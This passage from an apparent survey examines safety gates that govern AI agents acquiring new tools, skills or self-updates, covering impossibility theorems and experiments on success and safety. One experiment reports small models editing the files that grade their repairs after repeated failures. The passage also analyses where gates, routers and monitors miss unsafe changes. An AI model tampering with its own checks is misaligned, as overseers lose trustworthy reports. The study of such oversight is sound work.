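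The exception is when δₙ falls more slowly, as 1/(n ln² n). Its sum is still finite, and the best classifier can satisfy both conditions, though its acceptances grow slowly. If the false acceptance rates are allowed to add up to 1, the weaker judge can accept at most about 9 of 100 safe changes, 33 of 10,000 or 87 of a million.

Scrivens contrasts classifiers with verifiers, which accept a change only if they can prove it safe. In one example, a robot controller is known to keep a distance of at least m from every obstacle. If changing its parameters by one unit can move the robot's path by at most L, any change smaller than m/L is safe, and the verifier accepts it. This verifier never accepts an unsafe change if L is right and the robot stays within the tested scenarios. A verifier that accepts half of all safe proposals would accept 500,000 out of a million safe ones.

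That comparison overstates the difference between proving and classifying. The verifier's rule is also a yes-or-no decision based on one feature, the size of the change. It falls outside the theorem because no unsafe change is that small, so safe and unsafe changes don't fully overlap in this feature. A classifier using the same feature could fall outside it too. Whether a gate does so depends on the information it has, as in Ray's result. The 500,000 accepted changes would also all stay close to the same starting point, and safe changes aren't necessarily improvements.

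The evidence from actual models is limited. In a test on GPT-2, all 50 changes sampled inside the verifier's radius were "safe", meaning that the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had not doubled. That result is compatible with up to 5.8% of changes being unsafe, and Scrivens had estimated L from samples. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that all 18 classifier configurations it tested failed the paired conditions. But the separations it measured were only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations. At separations this small, a classifier that accepts 1% of unsafe changes can accept only about 1.3% of safe ones.

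Extra testing can help when the overlap comes from noisy measurements. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) describes a gate that divides a fixed error budget among all future changes and accepts each one only if it passes a statistical test. In the bell-curve example, averaging k independent measurements multiplies the separation by √k. When d = 1, averaging 23 measurements would let a gate accept half of all safe changes and only one in a million unsafe ones. The gate then misses fewer improvements, and the main drawback is the extra evaluation.

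Scrivens's theorem assumes that a model's parameters change continuously, so it may not apply to the choice of whether to install a tool. A benchmark of 100 separate tasks can't reveal a slow decline in what the gate accepts. Detecting that decline requires a long run in which the agent keeps what it acquires and is offered both good and bad tools throughout. If the theorem carries over, a gate with a fixed threshold will admit more and more bad tools, while one with a shrinking error allowance will eventually refuse nearly all the good ones.

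### Why no program can recognise every improvement

Scrivens's limit comes from overlapping features. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that applies even to a gate that can read a candidate's entire code. The gate is a certifier, a program that takes the current agent p and a proposed replacement q and always stops with a decision. A certifier is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

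No certifier can be both. In their proof, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input and 0 otherwise, and the current agent p scores 0. They construct a replacement q that runs the certifier on the pair (p, q) and then does the opposite of what would justify the decision:

- If the certifier accepts q, q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the certifier has accepted a non-improvement.
- If the certifier rejects q, q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the certifier has missed an improvement.

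A program can refer to its own code in this way by a standard theorem of computability. Even a randomized certifier can't be right at least two thirds of the time on every pair. Hiding the certifier's code makes q harder to find, but q still exists. The impossibility result doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

Limits on time and on the number of proposals remove the problem. Suppose the score counts only what a program does within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each generated within a time limit. The gate can then run every candidate and compare the results. The contrary program no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate within T steps, and the gate takes longer. A benchmark with time limits and a finite set of candidate tools meets these conditions, so the theorem doesn't imply a minimum governance cost for it.

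However, the guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raises this score while making the agent worse. For example, an agent might solve ten tasks, all too slowly to count. Each update makes one task fast enough and breaks another. After five updates, the gate's score rises from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve without a time limit falls from 10 to 5. If a gate tests new tools under a time limit, the external oracle should sometimes allow more time than the gate does.

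A gate can also keep soundness and give up completeness by accepting only changes that come with a proof of improvement. Such a gate necessarily rejects infinitely many real improvements. L3M makes a similar trade when it checks which effects a new tool declares. A tool with a network call in a branch that never runs is harmless, but an agent without network access can't add it. A benchmark with agent-written tools may therefore contain false denials even if the check works as designed.

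### The least work an acquisition takes

Gates can also increase the work needed to acquire a capability without making it unattainable. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) provides a way to define that work. The least work for a task is the smallest amount of computation with which a system, starting from a given state, can reach a required level of performance. The definition also limits how much task-specific input the system may receive. If no permitted input leads to success, the least work is infinite. A capability gap is then a task whose least work is infinite without a component and finite with it.

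An acquisition task starts from a list of requirements. Each names a later task, the performance the system must reach on it, and limits on input and work. The acquisition task is to produce any state of the system that meets all the requirements. Its least work is

min {work of a run that starts from a given state, receives at most λ symbols of input and produces a qualifying state}.

Sunehag calls this the acquisition depth when λ is a small margin above the length of the shortest program that produces a qualifying state on a fixed reference computer.

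The limit on input matters because an accidental hint in a prompt can remove most of the work that a benchmark is supposed to measure. In one of Sunehag's examples, a procedure searches for a string of n bits, and each bit it receives in advance halves the search. With n = 20, it needs about a million tests with no hint and 1,024 with a ten-bit hint. By the same arithmetic, 16 bits, or two characters of ordinary text, can identify one skill among the 34,000 that Liu and colleagues' agents had to search.

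One successful run shows only that an acquisition requires no more work than that run used. Proving that the acquisition is difficult would require ruling out every way to do it with less work, which a benchmark of real agents can't do.

Sunehag's acquisition task has no gate, but one can be added by counting only the runs it allows and including the work of making requests. If the gate only forbids some runs and adds steps to others, the least work needed to succeed can't fall. Suppose it rises from 30 tool calls to 42. The gate then makes the task impossible with a limit of 40 calls but not with a limit of 50, so evaluators should measure governance cost at several limits. A particular agent may still do better with the gate, as in the earlier calendar example.

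Real agents seldom find the run that takes the least work, so Sunehag also defines a reliable work budget, the smallest budget that gives a required chance of success. A 90% chance takes 5 independent attempts if each succeeds 40% of the time, and 22 if each succeeds 10% of the time. A gate that lowered the success rate per attempt from 40% to 10% would reduce overall success from 92% to 41% for an agent limited to 5 attempts, but an agent with 22 attempts would still succeed about 90% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply if the gate follows a fixed rule and the agent keeps making the same request, because every attempt would be refused.

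## Experiments that withhold a capability and let the agent acquire it

The fixed, open and supplied arms are enough to show how much acquisition helps, without measuring how much the gate lowers performance. The experiments below include some of these arms. The differences they report range from about 1 percentage point to more than 70, and much of that range comes from how much the tasks depend on the missing capability.

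### A robot that learns a missing skill

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, sent a simulated household robot to fetch objects, such as a mug from a closed kitchen cabinet. In one condition, they told the robot where the object was but removed a skill it needed, such as opening the cabinet. CHASE, their system, can learn the skill during the task:

1. A general-purpose model tries to perform the operation, using camera images and a diagnosis of its earlier failures.
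2. The system keeps the stretches of movement that had the intended physical effect, such as an open door, according to a separate check.
3. It trains a small control policy on those stretches.
4. It tests the policy on arrangements that were not in the training data, and adds it to the robot's skill library only if it meets criteria set beforehand.

| Agent | Success, skill missing | Success, skill missing and location unknown | Time per episode, all conditions |
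|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, but has only fixed skills | 0–10% | 0–10% | 3–5.5 minutes |
| General model acts directly and learns no skill | 25–50% | 20–40% | 5–10 minutes |
| CHASE | 60–85% | 50–80% | 10–30 minutes |

Each agent made 60 attempts in each of the two conditions, 20 in each of three scenes. Wang and colleagues report measured results, but only the lowest and highest success rates across scenes or configurations. If the ranges refer to the three scenes, CHASE's average success rate was between 68% and 77% when only the skill was missing, and the fixed-skill agent's was between 3% and 7%. Acquisition dependence would then be about 62 to 73 percentage points. To succeed, the robot had to deliver and release the right object, which the grader checked using simulator data that the robot couldn't see.

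If the gap were strict, the fixed-skill agent would score zero. A rate of 10% means two successes in 20 attempts, so either the remaining skills were sometimes enough or the grader marked a failure as a success. This matters little because even the least favourable comparison, 60% against 10%, shows a difference of 50 percentage points.

Learned skills do not account for the whole effect, however. The general model succeeded in 25% to 50% of attempts without learning anything reusable. CHASE uses such a model for its first attempts, one of which can finish the job before the robot has learned a new skill. The comparison therefore measures the combined value of improvising and learning.

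The last step of the procedure gates new capabilities by testing whether a skill works, not whether the robot is allowed to have it. Wang and colleagues switched off several other components in turn, but they report no run without this test, so it is unknown how much the test hinders the robot.

The robot took up to 30 minutes to learn to open a drawer or cabinet or to remove a lid, and up to 40 minutes to learn to lift an obstructing object. A ten-minute limit per task could have removed much of CHASE's advantage. But the robot can reuse the skills it learns, which succeeded at least 70% to 75% of the time in new arrangements without further learning. A benchmark that resets the skill library before each task counts the full learning time every time, which is right for measuring one acquisition but overstates the learning time for a robot that keeps its skills.

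CHASE's results also give a rough estimate of acquisition loss. When the location was unknown but the robot had all the skills it needed, CHASE succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts. When the robot also had to acquire a skill, the range was 50% to 80%, a drop of 20 points at the low end and 10 at the high end. The comparison is loose because the first range covers six scenes and the second only three of them. Tests on a physical robot don't inform this estimate because they measured searching and inspection and didn't require learning a new skill.

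### Removing skills that have substitutes

In *DynaHarness* (2026), a simulated robot arm has a library of programmed skills, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. It can also use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A language model chooses which skill to use next, or whether to use the learned policy. During development, the researchers analysed the robot's failures and added five skills: pushing an object, sliding a drawer, turning a knob, swinging a door and returning the arm to an earlier position.

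They then removed those five skills and reran 800 episodes (40 tasks with 20 starting positions each). Success fell from 73.6% to 64.8%. In 82 episodes only the full system succeeded, and in 11 only the reduced one did. On 800 new starting positions, generated after development had ended, success fell from 75.2% to 65.8%, with 85 episodes where only the full system succeeded and 9 where only the reduced one did.

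The robot gained these skills between tasks, so it acquires nothing during a run in either experimental arm. In the terms used here, the 8.9 points are the supplied arm's score minus the fixed arm's. This difference is much smaller than the effect in CHASE because many tasks never needed the five skills, and the robot could still complete some of the others without them.

In a made-up example, 30% of tasks use a skill, and the robot solves 80% of those tasks with the skill and 50% without it, by another method. Removing the skill lowers the robot's success rate by 30 percentage points on those tasks but by only 9 overall. If every task used the skill and the robot had no other method, removing it would lower the overall rate by 80 points, even though the skill worked no better.

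The researchers also removed other groups of skills from the same robot, again over 800 episodes:

| Skills removed | Success with them | Success without them | Episodes won only with them | Episodes won only without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven for handling objects | 74.0% | 16.6% | 469 | 10 |
| Five added during development | 73.6% | 64.8% | 82 | 11 |
| Six for recovering from failures | 74.0% | 73.1% | 15 | 8 |

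The same robot on the same tasks loses 57, 9 or about 1 point, depending on what else it can use. The smallest loss could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Even the largest removal left the learned policy available as a substitute. That policy solves 16.2% of the episodes by itself, almost exactly what the robot managed without the seven skills.

Substitution happens during ordinary runs too. In one episode, the robot had to push a plate to the front of the stove. The controller rejected the push because the gripper was too narrow, so the robot picked up the plate and carried it instead. A benchmark testing whether the robot can acquire a pushing skill would have to make carrying impossible.

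#### Failures that come from the removal itself

Some of the 8.9-point loss may have little to do with the missing skills. The researchers removed the five skills from the list the language model chooses from, but other parts of the system kept requesting them, and the logs contain 539 rejected requests. The researchers also flagged 51 failures in the reduced arm as affected by problems in running the system. If all 51 episodes would otherwise have succeeded, the net loss would shrink from 71 episodes to 20, or 2.5 points. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how uncertain the estimate is despite a p-value below 10⁻¹³.

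An earlier run, in which the language model could still see the removed skills in its list, scored 61.4%, about 3 points lower still. Removing the learned policy disrupted planning even more. The language model made 17 planning calls per episode, compared with about 4 in the full system, and kept proposing an option that no longer existed. Of the 236 failures in that arm, 221 were flagged.

In a fixed arm, the designer has to remove every reference to the withheld capability. Otherwise the agent will waste its budget on calls that can't work, and the results will exaggerate how much the agent depends on the capability.

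The robot's controller reads the benchmark's success check during each episode and stops when the check registers success, so the check is not independent of the system it scores. The controller also remembers a success that the robot later undoes, for example by turning a stove off and then on again. In a separate comparison, success fell from 73.1% to 69.6% without this memory. Both arms of the five-skill comparison had the same help, but one may have benefited more than the other.

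### Finding tools in a large collection

Software agents often face a collection of tools too large to fit in the prompt. The tool they need exists and they may use it, but they have to find it first. Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *TheMCPCompany*, built a simulated software company with more than 18,000 tools for services such as GitLab, a chat system and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They adapted 175 office tasks from an earlier benchmark and gave agents one of three ways to do them:

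- a text-based web browser and no task-specific tools
- a search function that takes a short description and returns the tools that match it best
- a small set of tools, 6.5 on average, that the researchers had chosen as sufficient for the task

A script checked the results of each task. These are the shares of tasks the agents fully completed:

| Model | Browser | Tool search | Tools supplied | Acquisition loss |
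|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 47.4% | 8.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 39.4% | 48.0% | 8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0% | 27.4% | 36.0% | 8.6 points |
| o3 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 3.4 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.6% | 22.9% | 38.9% | 16.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 44.6% | 2.3 points |

The average loss is 7.8 points, or 8.4 on the benchmark's own score, which gives partial credit. GPT-5's loss is four tasks out of 175, which could be chance. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may search better, but Liu and colleagues measured a loss of 11.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that the problem persists.

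The browser condition is not a fixed arm because a browser gives agents another way to use the same services. The experiment therefore measures acquisition loss but not acquisition dependence. GPT-5-mini even did slightly worse with tool search than with the browser.

#### Why searching agents fail

The obvious explanation for the loss is that agents don't find the right tools. To test this, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues read the logs of the 24 tasks that GPT-4.1 solved with supplied tools but failed when it had to search:

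| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| It found the right tools but didn't follow the instructions precisely | 12 |
| It used the wrong tools and departed from the instructions | 8 |
| It failed to find the tools, said so and stopped | 3 |
| Other | 1 |

In one case of the first kind, the agent was supposed to delete all the GitLab repositories but deleted only some. In a case of the second kind, the agent had to send someone a direct message, but it first found a tool for posting to a channel, so it posted there and tagged the person. The researchers suspect that searching lengthens the context and makes the model worse at following instructions.

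Chance may explain some of these failures too. GPT-4.1 completed 63 tasks with supplied tools and 48 with search, a difference of 15. If it solved 24 tasks only with supplied tools, it must have solved 9 only with search. Searching can rarely be better than having the right tools from the start, so most of those 9 probably came from a lucky run with search or an unlucky one with supplied tools. Chance may also account for a similar number of the 24. The drop from 63 to 48 is probably real, since McNemar's exact test gives p ≈ 0.014 for a split of 24 to 9, but a single run of each task can't show which failures the search caused.

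The search results also suggest that finding more of the tools doesn't guarantee a smaller drop in score. Opus 4.1 found 70% of the tools the researchers had selected and lost 8.6 points, while GPT-5 found 59% and lost 2.3. The selected sets contain some unnecessary tools, so an agent doesn't have to find every tool in them.

An agent's success depends heavily on whether it works out what it needs. Searching with the task description returned only 16% of the selected tools among the top 20 results, because the words in a task often don't resemble those in a tool's description. GPT-4.1 found 45% by writing its own queries. An agent may also need information that the task doesn't give, such as a username for sending a chat message. GPT-5 often noticed such requirements from a tool's arguments and searched for a way to look up the missing value, while GPT-4.1 was more likely to search only after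 a call had failed.

No model solved more than one of the seven more complex tasks in the Azure cloud. When GPT-5 lacked the quota to create a web application in one region, it didn't try another region or another type of service. The published results don't include runs of these tasks with the tools supplied, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from finding tools.

#### Getting more tools during the task

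Qiao and colleagues tested intermediate steps between making an agent search for tools and supplying them. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 increasing help on Δτ-Bench, whose tools change from version to version. They first limited the search to the right subject area, then supplied every tool the task uses in any version, then only the relevant tools that currently work, and finally those tools with the right sequence for using them. Success rose at each step except the last. Once the agent had the right tools, it failed mainly by using them incorrectly.

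Irrelevant tools were part of the difficulty. The strongest system in the main test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, retrieved about 90% of the required tools, but only a fifth of the tools it retrieved were relevant.

Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing a fixed arm with an open one. Their system, STEWARD, gives the agent an initial selection of tools and written procedures. Success rose by 8.65 points when the agent could also search for more tools during the task. Letting it search only for more procedures made little difference, presumably because procedures are of little use without the tools they refer to. The 8.65 points do not strictly measure dependence, because the initial selection was already enough for some tasks.

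The grader in Δτ-Bench passes an agent if the final database contains all the required changes, even if the agent has made other changes too. For example, a run would still pass if the agent had also cancelled somebody else's booking. A gate experiment would need a stricter check, because an agent with more tools has more ways to do damage.

### Asking for information before it is needed

In the experiments so far, the agent usually has some sign that it lacks something, such as a closed cabinet or a failed call. *Ask Now, Use Later* removes that sign. It uses 20 simulated users with 284 standing rules between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. An agent first helps a user with everyday tasks and may ask about such rules, although it doesn't need them yet. Later, with the user offline, it must make a decision that depends on one of them, such as whether to accept an invitation.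 A program compares the agent's first relevant decision with the one the rule requires.

Like the acceptance tests described earlier, the selection process tested agents with and without the missing capability. The researchers kept a decision only if a test agent that knew the rule got it right in at least two of three runs and one that didn't know the rule got it right in at most one.

The condition in which agents may ask questions is an open arm, because the simulated user answers any question that matches a hidden rule. A second, supplied arm gives the agent the relevant rule just before the decision. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the supplied arm scored 62.1 to 76.6 points higher. All of that difference is acquisition loss, and it is several times larger than the loss in TheMCPCompany.

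The agents mostly failed to get the information in the first place. Telling them they could ask about standing rules recovered at most 15.5% of the difference, or about 12 points for any model, even when the experiment also fixed when they had to ask. An agent that is required to ask still has to guess which of a person's many preferences will matter later.

The design makes this unusually hard. The researchers chose rules that go against what a helpful agent would do by default. For 28% of the rules, they selected no earlier tasks involving the relevant kind of action, so the agent had little reason to think of those rules. An agent that knows it needs a supplier's ledger has a much easier question to ask, so these results don't predict how often it would fail to ask for the folder.

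They do suggest that evaluators should control how visible a gap is. In the easiest version of the ledger task, the agent could get a "permission denied" message for a folder named in the prompt. In a harder version, the folder would be absent from the agent's file listings. In the hardest, the agent would be asked only whether the company's payments are correct, and would have to realise that the supplier keeps its own record. All three versions have the same missing file and the same answer, so differences between their scores would show how much success depends on noticing the gap.

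### Acquired skills that don't help

If an agent can already do a task, acquiring something new may not help and may even make the agent perform worse. Qiao and colleagues tested four methods that write skills from an agent's past runs. With the first version of the tools, all four methods made the agent succeed more often than it did without skills. As the tools changed, this advantage became less reliable, and with the third and fifth versions, one method, AutoSkill, did worse than the agent without skills.

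In the third version, on tasks whose shortest solution had become longer, two of the methods scored zero on a measure that combines success with efficiency, while the agent without skills scored about 11%. Every version still offered all the original functions, so no task required a learned skill. But a skill can become outdated when the tools it describes disappear, and an agent that follows it may miss a solution it would otherwise have found.

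In *DynaHarness*, the developers had a method for putting objects into a microwave and extended it to every surface that belongs to a larger fixture. That included the flat top of a stove, so the robot began trying to insert pots and pans into a space 5 millimetres high. On five tasks that required placing something on the stove, its successes fell from 80 to 1 out of 100. The developers withdrew the change, and all five tasks recovered in the next round.

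As in *SkillsBench*, a bad skill can do such harm only where the agent already had some success. An average change near zero can hide these losses. If a new tool lets the agent solve ten tasks out of 100 that it used to fail, but makes it fail ten that it used to solve, the success rate stays the same, though an operator might want the tool for the first ten. Evaluators should therefore report both gains and losses, as *DynaHarness* does, and separate tasks that need the tool from tasks that don't.

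### Where acquisition loses success

An agent with a capability gap has to notice what is missing, obtain it and then use it properly. Agents struggled with different steps in different experiments. The agents in *Ask Now, Use Later* rarely noticed what they lacked. CHASE's general model had more trouble obtaining what was missing, since its exploratory attempts succeeded only a little more than half the time in the worst cases. In TheMCPCompany, GPT-4.1 often had the right tools but failed to use them properly.

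These differences affect what a gate experiment can measure, because a gate on new capabilities can only refuse what the agent tries to acquire. Suppose an agent notices 90% of gaps, obtains what it needs in 95% of those cases and then completes the task 85% of the time (invented rates). Its success in the open arm is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 73%.

If a gate wrongly refuses a fifth of the agent's acquisitions and each refusal is final, success falls by a fifth, so the governance cost is about 15 points. If the agent noticed only 15% of gaps, its success without the gate would be 12%, and the governance cost of the same gate would be only 2.4 points, because the agent would make fewer requests for it to refuse.

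A low governance cost is hard to interpret unless the agent does well in the open arm. Evaluators should log whether the agent identified the missing capability, obtained it and then used it. They can also name the missing capability in the prompt to measure how much the gate reduces success for an agent that knows what to ask for.

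## Experiments with a gate on new capabilities

No published benchmark appears to combine a strict capability gap, a gate and an external oracle. Several studies test a gate that controls which tools an agent can use or which changes to itself it can keep, but their agents can usually do many of the tasks without gaining new capabilities. These studies are therefore better evidence of what a gate blocks than of how much it reduces the success of an agent with a real capability gap.

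### The cost in task success

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that comes closest to measuring governance cost. Their simulated robot arm starts with skills for grasping an object, aligning it with a target and placing it. Each round produces a new version of one skill. Some versions are real improvements, while others contain a fault the researchers planted, such as a changed input format, broader permissions, erratic movement or a missing recovery method.

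The robot keeps its original skills in the fixed arm and installs every new version in the open arm. In the gated arm, a new version has to pass several stages:

1. The gate compares it with the old version and with the policy, looking at its inputs and outputs, permissions, behaviour and means of recovery.
2. The gate tests it in a sandbox, with disturbances such as corrupted observations.
3. The new version runs in "shadow" mode, where both versions receive the same live input but only the old one controls the robot.
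4. If the results meet fixed thresholds, the gate activates the new version, monitors it, and restores the old one if problems appear.

These are the results in the last of six rounds, averaged over 15 runs with different random seeds:

| | Fixed | Gated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 67.4% | 72.9% |
| Unsafe upgrades activated | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Actual or near policy violations | 10.2% | 9.4% | 28.2% |

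Performance is 5.5 points lower with the gate, but the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.094). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 0.6, so the gate may cause no loss or may cancel the whole benefit of upgrading. Qin and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of this size would take 25 to 30 runs.

Their averages suggest that the gate loses most of the benefit, although they conclude that it preserves most of it. Installing every version raised success by 7.4 points over the original skills. With the gate, the gain was 1.9 points, about a quarter as much, and even that could be due to chance. An operator might still prefer to forgo some of the lost benefit. For example, it would be correct to refuse one upgraded skill they describe, which grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check, so it succeeds more often but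 makes failures harder to recover from.

The safety difference is much clearer. Unsafe upgrades occurred in 9 of the 15 open runs (the 60%) and in none of the gated runs (p = 0.003). But that rate was 100% in round four, so it probably depends on which versions the experiment supplies in each round. The planted faults also match the four properties that the gate checks, so they are easier to catch than faults nobody anticipated.

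The simulation leaves out worn motors, communication delays and people near the robot. It also makes recovery too easy, because the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, while a real arm might be in the middle of lifting something. The most important omission for measuring how much governance hinders an agent is a capability gap. The robot succeeds at about two thirds of its tasks with the original skills, so a refused upgrade leaves it with a skill that usually works. By contrast, the ledger agent has no older copy of the supplier's file to fall back on.

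#### Hiding tools the task shouldn't need

Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, report a much smaller loss. Their system, AgentWarden, works with OpenClaw, an open-source runtime for personal-assistant agents. OpenClaw offers the agent every tool in every session. AgentWarden instead classifies the task from the user's first message, for example as summarising or web research, and shows the agent only the tools that a learned policy selects for that type of task. A separate router checks each tool call before it runs.

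The policy learns from a log of earlier sessions, with the reward

R = U − 0.3 × (1 − s) − 5P

where U is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, s is the share of offered tools that it used, and P is the number of calls the router blocked. A blocked call thus costs five times as much as a failed task. Training therefore pushes the policy to hide any tool the router might block, even if some tasks need it.

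In Sidik and Rokach's test on 100 tasks, AgentWarden cut the average number of tools offered from 13.0 to 4.5. The agent called about one tool per task either way. Their main measure, the number of tools called divided by the number offered, rose from 0.078 to 0.227, nearly all because AgentWarden offered fewer tools. This measure doesn't show whether the agent got the right ones. The share of blocked calls was 4.8% with the full system and 13.7% when fixed rules replaced the learned policy. These percentages are hard to interpret because Sidik and Rokach also list 5.6% for the version with no controls, where nothing should block a call.

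The evaluation of AgentWarden measured usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests tool-using agents with and without prompt injection. In the runs without attacks, the agent completed 90.7% of the 97 tasks with no defence and 89.7% with AgentWarden, a difference of one task. However, AgentWarden only reduced the success rate of attacks from 90.3% to 88.9%. Because it barely changed either rate, the result is little evidence of how much a gate that does stop attacks would reduce usefulness.

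AgentWarden also gives the agent no way to ask for a hidden tool. If the policy hides something the task needs, the agent can't close that capability gap and may not notice it.

#### Learning under a fixed limit on authority

In *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), an agent can keep learning and writing new skills, but only the operator can extend its authority. The operator sets a ceiling ℓ, which lists the kinds of effect the agent may have, such as editing source code. For each proposed action π, the gate estimates A(π), all the effects the action could have, and allows it only if

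A(π) ⊑ ℓ

which means that none of those effects falls outside the ceiling. The estimate has to cover combinations as well, such as a skill that reads a secret and then sends it over the network.

Qin and colleagues prove that the probability of any action exceeding the ceiling during a run is at most the sum of the probabilities that A misses an effect, that the software enforcing the gate fails, and that someone substitutes a different policy without detection. This bound doesn't depend on what the agent learns, so an agent that draws the wrong lessons may become less useful but doesn't gain authority. L3M relies on much the same separation between learning and authority. The hard part is building a reliable A, and Qin and colleagues don't claim to have one for agents that can run arbitrary programs.

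The experiments tested the gate on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which had to repair faulty programs. The gate let them edit source code but not the files that determine whether a repair passes. Without the gate, Qwen edited those files in 31% of its runs and Mistral in 27%, after repeated messages that the program was still failing. With the gate, no edits to those files went through.

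The effect on success varied by task. On one task, Qwen repaired the program in all 12 gated runs and in 9 of 12 ungated ones. The gate may have kept it from wasting attempts on the grading files, but a difference of three runs could easily be chance (p = 0.25 by the exact paired test). On each model's hardest task, neither arm succeeded in any of 12 runs, so those tasks couldn't show whether the gate reduces success. The experiment shows that an agent can be contained without an obvious loss of competence, but none of the repairs required a forbidden file, so it doesn't test what happens when the agent needs something beyond the ceiling.

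### Good requests that gates refuse

A success rate can stay high despite many false denials if the agent has another way to do the task. In the robot study, Qin and colleagues first tested the gate's early checks on 18 good upgrades and 24 faulty ones. The checks accepted all the good upgrades and stopped 18 of the faulty ones. The other six were close to the thresholds and were left for later stages to catch.

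A separate test used one set of thresholds for simulation, a stricter set for ordinary operation and the strictest for a robot that works near people. The gate stopped every faulty upgrade under all three sets, but it also seems to have refused 54%, 59% and 64% of the good ones, respectively. The paper labels these percentages with an abbreviation that it uses elsewhere for faulty upgrades the gate accepted, but the accompanying text describes refusals. The percentages also match 49, 53 and 58 out of 90, the total expected from 18 good upgrades in each of five runs.

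If that reading is right, the gate rejected more than half of the good upgrades. Yet task success was only about two points lower at the strictest setting (75.4%) than at the loosest (77.3%). The same rejections could have reduced success far more on capability-gap tasks.

#### Scripted tests of the boundary

In Agent libOS, an agent can add tools without gaining permissions. Zhang's main test of the system has 33 tasks, each with a scripted plan that lists the operations to attempt. The plans load skills, install generated tools, start child agents and connect to remote services, and they include both permitted and forbidden operations. Zhang reports that all 33 tasks passed, and that the system carried out all 119 permitted operations and no unauthorized ones.

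Such a test shows whether the gate applies its rules correctly. It can't measure how useful a model would be behind the gate, because the script already contains the right requests, whereas a model might overlook a missing tool, request the wrong one or give up after a refusal. The 0 of 119 also doesn't estimate how often the gate would refuse legitimate requests in real use, since a working agent will try things that the script's author didn't think of.

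Scripts do make it easy to compare versions of the gate, because every version faces the same plans. Zhang removed three protections one at a time and also tried three deliberately simple alternatives:

| Version | Tasks passed | Tasks without a safety failure | Unauthorized operations | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33 | 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| No approval at the point of use | 32 | 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
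| No separation between agents' memory areas | 33 | 31 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| No limit on what child agents inherit | 33 | 32 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |
| Plain wrapper around the tools | 30 | 13 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 31 | 13 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Fixed rules for each category of tool | 24 | 13 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |

Removing approval at the point of use did not let anything unauthorized through. Either another protection covers the same cases, or no task in the suite depends on this approval. Removing either of the other two protections caused one or two violations and no false denials.

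The fixed rules for tool categories refused 15 of 24 permitted operations and still let through 20 unauthorized ones, as many as the plain wrapper did. Refusing more didn't make this gate safer, because a category such as "file tools" contains both harmless and harmful uses. These alternatives deliberately leave out protections, so their scores don't represent commercial products.

Zhang also ran a real model on four kinds of work, including software maintenance and handling a customer's refund in a browser. All 12 runs were safe and successful, but 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. There were no runs without the gate for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the gate hinders the model.

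Another experiment with a real model compared two arms with the same permissions. In one, the agent saw every tool description at the start, and in the other it loaded groups of tools as it needed them. Both arms reached the required final state in all 15 runs. Loading tools on demand took an average of 6.6 model calls per task instead of 3.7, but used about a third fewer prompt tokens. A tight limit on calls could therefore have caused an acquisition loss that this experiment didn't show.

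#### Mistakes by a trained classifier

AgentWarden's router uses fixed rules and a small trained model, and the trained model made some clear mistakes. Sidik and Rokach generated 400 benign tasks and 100 attacks, which led to 447 tool calls. The router blocked 26.2% of these calls, or about 117, including all 70 attempts to run a shell command and all 8 attempts to start a sub-agent. About 22 of the blocked calls were harmless file writes. They blame the model's mistakes on its training data, in which 95% of the examples belonged to one class.

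There were probably more false denials than those 22. The router always blocks shell commands, so a benign task that needs one must fail. Without a written standard for each task, nobody can tell how many of the 70 refusals were correct.

#### Refusals for lack of evidence

A gate may also refuse a good change because it has too few test results. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes accepting an update only if a cautious estimate of its benefit passes a threshold. The estimate is

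L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

where d is the average improvement that an evaluator reports over n tests. Evaluators can be too generous, so m further tests compare this one with a more trusted evaluation, and w is the average amount by which it overstates the improvement. The square roots allow for chance. The permitted error rates, e and c, shrink with each new update so that the total risk stays bounded. Later updates therefore need stronger evidence, as with the shrinking allowances in Scrivens's analysis.

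Lonkar tested the rule on simulated numbers, with no agent involved. Score changes could range from −1 to 1. A good update improved the main score by 0.25, and the gate required L to be at least 0.05. A second check required L to be at least −0.20 for an ability that the update should not damage.

With 5,000 tests in each sample, the gate accepted between 52.6% and 76.2% of the good updates, depending on how biased the evaluator was. The formula subtracts that bias, so the acceptance rate should hardly depend on it. The reason for the spread is unclear. With 20,000 tests in each sample, the gate accepted every good update.

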